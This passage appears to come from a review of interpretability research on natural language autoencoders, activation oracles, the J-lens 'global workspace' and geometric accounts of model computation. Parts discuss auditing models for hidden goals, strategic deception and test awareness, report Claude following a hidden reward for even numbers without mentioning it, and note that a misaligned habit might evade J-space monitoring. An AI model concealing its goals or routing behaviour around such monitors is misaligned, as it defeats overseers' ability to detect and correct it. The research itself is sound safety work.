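Some claims that the input doesn't support may still be true of the model. For example, "the model is about to rhyme with rabbit" could be correct even if the poem hasn't mentioned a rabbit yet. Error rates for claims about the model's processing could therefore be lower or higher than those for claims about the input, and nobody has a direct way to measure them.

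### Hidden codes

An NLA might also succeed by using English as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so most of the information does not depend on the exact wording or the order of the points.

These tests would miss a code that relies on false descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the input mentions a lantern, and the reconstructor has learned to treat "mirror" as a sign of a lantern. Translating the description into French would change "mirror" to "miroir", and the reconstructor could still rebuild the activation.

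Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes. The texts came from templates, so Dingeto knew every fact in them. In all five standard runs, reconstruction came to depend on some false claims. Dingeto then gave the same descriptions to another reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect. So the effect of the false claims depended largely on the verbalizer and reconstructor having trained together.

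Dingeto also tested 1,517 specific claims from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing them one at a time with false ones. Only about 2 percent of the replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But even if it missed real dependence at the same rate here, the true figure would be only about 7 percent. Paraphrasing the text had little effect on the reconstruction, but masking the words that carry content made it much worse, so the reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the text's gist.

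### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that the problem would remain even if nobody ever found a hidden code. Their argument has four steps:

1. A description explains a state faithfully only if the role it gives the state is the one the state plays in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction test judges a description only by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
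3. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor has to know which activation it is, but not what it does.
4. A description that gives the state a false role can therefore score as well as a true one, as long as its wording leads to an equally close reconstruction.

They conclude that a high score supports only the part of a description that identifies the state. In one of their examples, the first part of the description is that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

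Network B, the small network that computes XOR by adding its inputs, gives an exact case. Its hidden units have only three combinations of values. Suppose a verbalizer described them like this:

| Hidden values | Description |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | The network compared the inputs and found that both are 0. |
| 1, 0 | The network compared the inputs and found that they differ. |
| 2, 1 | The network compared the inputs and found that both are 1. |

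A reconstructor could rebuild all three states perfectly from these sentences, which would give an FVE of 1. But network B never compares its inputs, so every sentence describes its steps incorrectly.

A defender of NLAs might object to the third step. An activation's effects depend on its numbers, so text that specified the numbers exactly would also determine the effects. That is true, and such text would contain enough information for an explanation. But it would not itself be an explanation, because a reader would still have to run the rest of the model to find out what the effects are.

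Zhang and Turner tested how much of a text description must be true for the activation to be reconstructed from it. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one for which they told Claude to make every statement false.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

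The two NLAs ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. This result goes further than Šekrst and Geld's argument because the claims were about the input, not the state's role. One likely reason for the similar reconstruction is that even Claude's false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly. Another NLA, whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67.

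Reinforcement learning did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every description in the warm start, it disappeared within 100 training steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. False statements that vary with the input can help reconstruction, so training would not remove them for the same reason.

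Zhang and Turner used a small model and little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 produces many more plausible claims, so larger models may do better. But its FVE is 0.61, lower than both of Zhang and Turner's, which is further evidence that the FVE is a poor guide to whether the descriptions are true.

### What edits to the text show

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not rely on reconstruction alone. They also tested whether changing a description would have a predictable effect on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and at the end of that line the NLA text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the results, and added it to the model's activation:

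h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The steering succeeded about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". It sometimes produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

The result shows that words in the description can correspond to directions that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan to write "rabbit", because a vector made from text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely in any poem.

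The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. In Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the plan, this consistently produced "mouse". In Opus 4.6 it did not change the rhyme. The activation in Opus may well have contained information about rabbits, but the rhyme evidently did not depend on that activation alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

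A second experiment avoids the problem of promoting particular words. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the text captures what the model believes about the situation before it chooses a number.

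In Šekrst and Geld's weaker reading, the difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers are penalized. They accept that the state is causally connected to the choice. But a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions and a tendency toward a certain output would all respond to the steering in the same way, so the experiment can't show which of them the state is.

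The weaker reading fits the published results at least as well. One test would be to ask Claude for any number, without mentioning a reward, and add the same vector. If even numbers still became rarer, the vector would be adding a new message, regardless of what the original activation contained. The effect is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter how often Claude gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

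Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about test awareness. Realistic prompts lower the NLA measure, but this would also happen if the state only tracked how artificial a prompt looks. Šekrst and Geld add that Anthropic's main safeguard, checking NLA hypotheses by other methods, is hardest to apply to hidden goals and strategic deception, which auditors most want to find. Planted goals, such as the one in Haiku 3.5, partly address this problem because researchers know the correct answer, but they have no such answer for a production model. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting claims about a state's identity separately from claims about its role, and treating the latter as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

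### Whether a verbalizer adds anything to the input

A description can also be true without revealing anything about the model. If an activation comes from a passage about dogs, the auditor could learn that "the text is about dogs" by reading the passage. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether verbalizers provide information available only from a model's internal states. They studied two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

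Earlier researchers had tested such methods with questions about facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input. Li and colleagues put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, giving it the input text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only copy averaged 64 percent correct over six kinds of question, while the verbalizers LIT and Patchscopes averaged 64 and 38 percent. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy scored 68 percent, LIT 61 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer uses any information beyond the input.

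Li and colleagues then trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's details fitted their name, so someone could often guess the country from the name. In another, the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and in a third, both the people and their details were pure fantasy. The table shows how often each method named the right country.

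| Details in the biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when the answer could be guessed from general knowledge. With the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. The verbalizer was apparently using its own knowledge instead of the target's. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites related evidence that familiar word associations can override the activation when a model describes it.

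The zeros are somewhat harder to interpret because the target model may retrieve a person's country only when someone asks about it. If so, the activation might not have contained the country, and a reliable verbalizer would have given no answer instead of a guess.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but their objection applies to some of the evidence for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their quantitative tests. The audit of Haiku 3.5 has a related weakness. The fictional Oxford study appeared in neither the auditor's prompts nor the NLA's training data, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the study, so it could have mentioned the study from memory. However, an NLA that came from the same model but was trained on a later layer did not mention reward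 models, which is some evidence that the verbalizer's text depended at least partly on the activations.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that NLAs can reveal something new. They took models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from each fine-tuned model's, and gave the difference to an NLA. The resulting text revealed the secret word for most of the models. They also found that an NLA trained on the original model can often be reused on a fine-tuned version, so the verbalizer does not need to learn the secret. These results answer much of Li and colleagues' objection, at least for a simple planted secret. They show that the word is present in the difference, but not how the model uses it to avoid revealing the secret.

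### Two proposed repairs

Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study instead of the verbalizer. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers to the model during training. They have to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model's training loss becomes

total loss = prediction loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much the second goal matters. This pushes the model to keep the chosen facts easy to read. New NLAs trained on the small artificial models then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared.

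The results were more modest for the language model Pythia-160M. NLA claims about which words had appeared in the text were true 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. Probes were more reliable, and a new probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Dingeto also edited true descriptions into false ones, choosing the edits that worsened the reconstruction score least. The probe still detected the false claims with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

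RECAP covers only facts that developers choose in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training. Dingeto acknowledges that RECAP shows what an activation stores, not what the model uses. Replacing the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behavior. Researchers also found with probes that a model may not use the information its activations store.

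Lek and colleagues change the verbalizer's reward instead. They point out that ordinary reconstruction can fail to reward true and useful information. Suppose an activation of length 1 points right, left, up or down with equal probability, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. The reconstructor must still choose a single vector u of length 1. Its squared error for an activation h is

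‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h · u)

For the two remaining possibilities, right and left, the values of h · u cancel, so the average error is 2 whatever u is. The average error would also be 2 with no description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough to show that the original activation points right, so the word earns a reward. The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained the usual way.

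| Model | Unsupported claims, usual NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the input, usual NLA | Accuracy on questions about the input, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contain fewer unsupported claims, with little or no loss of usefulness, but most of their claims are still unsupported. Its reward also depends only on recovering the activation, so Šekrst and Geld's argument still applies. Lek and colleagues themselves say that richer feedback does not guarantee a faithful account of the model's mechanisms.

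### Training on known answers

Activation oracles are the main supervised alternative to NLAs. An oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", instead of writing a general description. LIT is an early oracle. Researchers train oracles on activations for which they already know the answer, often because they put the answer in an earlier instruction to the model.

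Oracles are convenient when an auditor knows what to ask, but in the language-switching case, it would have been hard to think of asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. A question can also suggest its own answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that this makes an oracle's made-up claims harder to recognize than an NLA's. Simple changes in wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. Because the training answers are mostly about the content of a conversation, an oracle can also learn to identify states without learning what they do.

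The training answers could instead come from experiments on the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to describe what their features encode, how their internal activations affect one another, and which input tokens influence the output. Existing interpretability methods supplied the correct answers. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of these kinds. This training rewards correct claims about what a state does, but the model will also learn any mistakes the interpretability methods make.

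Behavior on altered prompts can provide an independent test of these descriptions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviors and measured how often they occurred after specific edits to the prompt. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so. As Anthropic describes it, a second AI then judges whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. It always sees the transcript, and in some trials it can also use an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. Text that only repeats the input can't help the second AI, and a description that identifies a state but gives it the wrong role can help only by luck.

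## Computation for which there are no ready words

A person could describe a network's whole computation in English, one multiplication at a time, but nobody could use the result. Researchers want a much shorter description that relies on names people already have, such as "Texas" or "rhyme". Experiments at Anthropic suggest that such names cover some of the most important steps in a model's reasoning, but only a small part of its activity.

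### Directions for words a model might say

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs of neurons, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. It assigns a direction in activation space to every token in a model's vocabulary. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the stream in the last layer, at that position and all later ones. They then average the result over many positions and a thousand prompts:

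J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

The model already has a matrix, W_U, that turns its last layer into a score for each token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the J-lens scores an activation h from an earlier layer like this:

scores = W_U J_ℓ h

Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Suppose a small step along some direction raises the later score for "Paris" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another. The average is 0, so the J-lens does not connect that direction with Paris. The highest-scoring tokens are therefore ones that the activation would tend to make the model say in general, even if the model never says them in this conversation.

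The J-space is the set of points that can be built by adding together positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations at any layer. Because the method finds only directions tied to tokens the model can output, its results are always readable, and their readability alone doesn't show that the model computes in words.

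### Silent steps in reasoning

When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" without mentioning a spider, but the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. When researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the model answered "6". On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

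Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers directly, so the model apparently uses the animal before it has worked out the number. If the animal swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Butlin and colleagues, in one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited, argue that because the J-lens looks for directions that affect later output, we should expect the directions it finds to be unusually influential. One experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers built a direction for each intermediate step without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

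| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the averaged direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation in the averaged direction, but it produced most of the effect. This is strong evidence that a small, readable part of an activation can matter more for an answer than the rest, but weaker evidence about computation in general, because every test ended with the model outputting a word.

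The readouts also leave out how the model gets from one step to the next. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent at successively later layers. It did not show how the model doubled 21. Nanda, who wrote another of the commentaries, describes the J-lens as a way to find a model's variables, which reveals little about its algorithms beyond what researchers can infer by changing those variables.

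Nanda's group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual tests worked, but the arithmetic and poetry tests did not, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate fact, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so these results did not show that Qwen works out the intermediate fact internally before answering.

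### What the model does without the words

A word can appear in the J-space without playing any part in the task. The researchers gave Claude eight passages whose language was clear but unstated, and swapped the language's name in the J-space for another, such as "Spanish" for "French". In a second experiment, they used eleven passages with lines of a fixed width and swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

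| Task | Is the language or number in the J-lens readout? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author who wrote in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Detect a sentence in another language | Yes | Almost never |
| State how many characters a line has | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
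| Continue the text with lines of the right width | Almost never | No |

After the swap, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. As with probes, reading "Spanish" from the activations did not by itself show that the model was using it. The line widths are a clearer example of processing without words. The model must track the length of a line to end it in the right place, but the number entered the J-space only when a question required it.

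The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on questions that need several silent steps fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists fluent speech, correct grammar and recall of simple facts among the abilities that do not need the J-space.

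This is only partly right about recall. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, the model's score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on summaries, translations and sonnets fell similarly. So the model could still recognize facts or find them in a text, but it had more trouble producing them on its own. Its performance on grade-school math problems held up when it wrote out its reasoning, probably because it could write down the intermediate results.

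In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare this division with one in the human brain, where recognizing a face, parsing a sentence and keeping one's balance happen automatically. They stress that information used only for routine tasks seems to stay out of the J-space until it is needed for another task. They also connect the finding to the earlier study in which Claude's description of how it added two numbers did not match the method it had used. On this view, even an honest and articulate model could report only some of what it does.

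A safety team that reads the J-space could therefore catch a plan the model is working out step by step but miss a harmful habit. The researchers warn that a misaligned behavior might become so well practiced that it no longer passes through the J-space.

### Outside the J-space is not beyond words

The nine-tenths figure measures how much activations vary, not how many ideas they contain, so it doesn't show that this share of a model's processing is impossible to put into words. The J-lens also can name only concepts that fit in one token. It shows "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, as two separate words, and Butlin and colleagues note that a concept such as "sheepdog" may have no token of its own. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. NLA text can express phrases and relations, but it includes many invented details.

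Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognize.

Qwen's vocabulary can reveal more because it includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Nanda's group found that the tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared when the model read ambiguous text, such as a line that might come from a poem. When the group pushed the activations away from the directions for these tokens, Qwen recognized puns and wordplay less often. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the egg's nutritional value. These findings are preliminary. Simply removing the directions had little effect, and pushing activations too far can damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept. If the findings hold up, an English-language model may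 have a similar state that the J-lens cannot label, because no English token means "work out what kind of sentence this is".

### Measuring a line by rotating a curve

In the line-width task, a model has to work out whether the next word will fit on a line of fixed width, though it receives the text as a sequence of tokens rather than as a laid-out page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and the central step in the paper's account has no ordinary name.

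As the model tracks how many characters a line has so far, its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. This curve takes up far fewer dimensions than giving each count its own, and it keeps neighboring counts easier to tell apart than they would be on a short straight line. A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is exact. That result alone would naturally have suggested that the model keeps its count along one straight direction.

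The model also uses the curve to compare the count with the line width. The widths lie on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. They then take a dot product, which is large when the line is nearly full.

A clock face gives a simplified, two-dimensional version. Let each character be one minute mark, or 6 degrees, and let the line be 50 characters wide. One head moves the count forward by 11 marks before comparing it with the width, and another moves it forward by 5. If r is the number of characters remaining, their dot products are

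first head: cos(6° × (r − 11))

second head: cos(6° × (r − 5))

| Characters so far | Remaining | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 17 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 39 | 11 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.81 | 1 |

Claude combines several heads with different offsets. The first head alone can't distinguish 17 remaining characters from 5, but two heads together can. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, this kind of comparison could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

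The model still has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. A flat boundary derived from average activations distinguished line breaks from other tokens in real data with an AUROC of 0.91.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the model. Removing the six-dimensional space that holds the count made predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the count with the average activation for another count changed where the model broke the line. They did not establish how the model settles on one width after reading several lines of slightly different lengths.

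The same count can also be described in words, using ten learned features that divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. These labels are accurate, and they helped the researchers find the mechanism after direct probing and patching had made little progress. But a list of ten ranges doesn't show the rotation. The researchers say that splitting one curve into many features imposes a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it. As with the circles in modular addition, the geometric account is shorter and explains more of what the network does.

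Similar curves may be common. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found them in several families of open models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but included no interventions to show that the models use them. It also found that automated descriptions of features that track position in the line were often plausible but missed that role, which was obvious from a graph of each feature's activity against position.

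### New words for machine concepts

People already have the idea of counting the characters in a line. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) focuses more on ideas that people lack. Its example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. The program may have recognized a general pattern that no one had a name for.

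Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. They also want new words even where an existing word seems to fit, because researchers tend to assume too much when a name is familiar. In 2017, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity matched human judgments of sentiment reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M" (M for "machine"), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. A new word might have helped in the first Othello study, where the researchers assumed that the network sorted discs into black and white.

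One could object that existing language is enough, because a long description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but point out that conversation would be awkward if people had to describe a house every time they meant one. A word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". They agree that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason to take new words seriously. Whether a neuron seems to have several unrelated meanings depends partly on which sets of inputs people have named. If there were a single word for "tigers and cars", a neuron that responds to both would seem to have one meaning instead of two. But the word would explain nothing unless people could use it to work out which other inputs activate the neuron or what the neuron does.

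Hewitt and colleagues also tried teaching a model new words by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only that token's vector. One such word let them control the length of answers. In a related experiment, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trained a word that made the small model Gemma-3-4B give one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack". They call a description that affects the model but seems wrong to people a "machine-only synonym". Gemma's choice is a reason not to treat a model's own description of a word as a plain English definition. The trained word itself is more like steering than explanation, because the researchers trained its vector to produce the answers they wanted.

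### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

The best evidence that people can acquire a machine's concepts comes from chess. In 2023, Schut and colleagues developed methods for finding concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, and for teaching them to people. They looked for ideas that were new to people but general enough to learn, whereas earlier researchers had looked inside chess engines for ideas that players already had, such as king safety.

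Hewitt and colleagues report that four grandmasters successfully learned these concepts. Each had won a world title in classical, blitz or women's classical chess, so they were probably not just learning standard ideas they had missed. Four players are too few to show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, especially since the researchers selected concepts that could be taught. The players were also already close to understanding the concepts, and most people would probably need to learn a great deal of chess first.

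A player who has learned to use a concept may still be unable to state it. Teaching can therefore show that people are able to learn a concept, even if it doesn't produce a written account of how the program computes it. Learning the concept would be enough for someone who wants to play better chess, but not for an auditor who has to predict when a model will fail.

### Readable without existing words

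The line-width study is good evidence that people can understand an account that isn't in existing human words. Anyone who knows some geometry can follow the rotation, predict what a change to the count will do, and check the prediction. "The model notices that the line is almost full" is easier to read, but it would equally describe a model that counted along a straight line. The mathematical account also gives the steps and the amounts, which a concept's name usually leaves out.

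A new term is more useful when it has a definition that other researchers can test. Without one, it only names something nobody yet understands. Gurnee and colleagues use "boundary heads" for the attention heads that compare the two curves, so others can check whether another model has heads that do the same.

Mathematical descriptions of computation also have limits. Gurnee and colleagues say that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for known quantities that vary smoothly, such as a count. It is much harder to apply to concepts like deception, because nobody knows which variables the axes should represent. And if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about large models, some computation can't be described briefly in any vocabulary, so new words would only give people more to read.
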